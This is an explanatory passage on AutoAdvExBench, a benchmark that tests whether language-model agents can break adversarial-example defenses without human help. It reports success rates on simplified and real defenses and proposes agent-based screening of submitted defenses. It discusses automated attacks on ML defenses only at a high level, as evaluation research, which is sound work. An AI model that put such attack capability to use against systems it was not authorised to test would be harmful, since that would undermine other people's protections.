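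*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model, acting as an agent, can break defenses against adversarial examples without human help. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on the benchmark, were among the people who had called such automation impossible. The benchmark includes simplified defenses, like homework exercises, and real ones with their designers' code.

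| Agent | Simplified defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| The group's main agent | 75% | 13% |
| Agent with a stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

These results disprove the 2020 claim in its strictest form, because software broke some real defenses by itself, but it failed to break most of them. The agent that did better on the exercises did worse on real code, so exercises are a poor guide to how well an agent can evaluate a published defense. The figures date from March 2025, and today's agents would probably break more defenses because language models have since become much better at long programming tasks.

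For text, the automated attacks by Nasr's group and AutoDojo already do part of the adapting, though people still have to set them up.

An agent can be useful without matching an expert. If it finds working adversarial examples within the stated threat model, the defense has failed on those inputs, and anyone can confirm this by running them. A conference could run an agent on every submitted defense, and even a 21% success rate would expose about one in five before reviewers attempted any attacks. The surviving defenses would still need human testers, because an agent that fails on 79% of real defenses provides almost no evidence that the ones it fails to break are robust.
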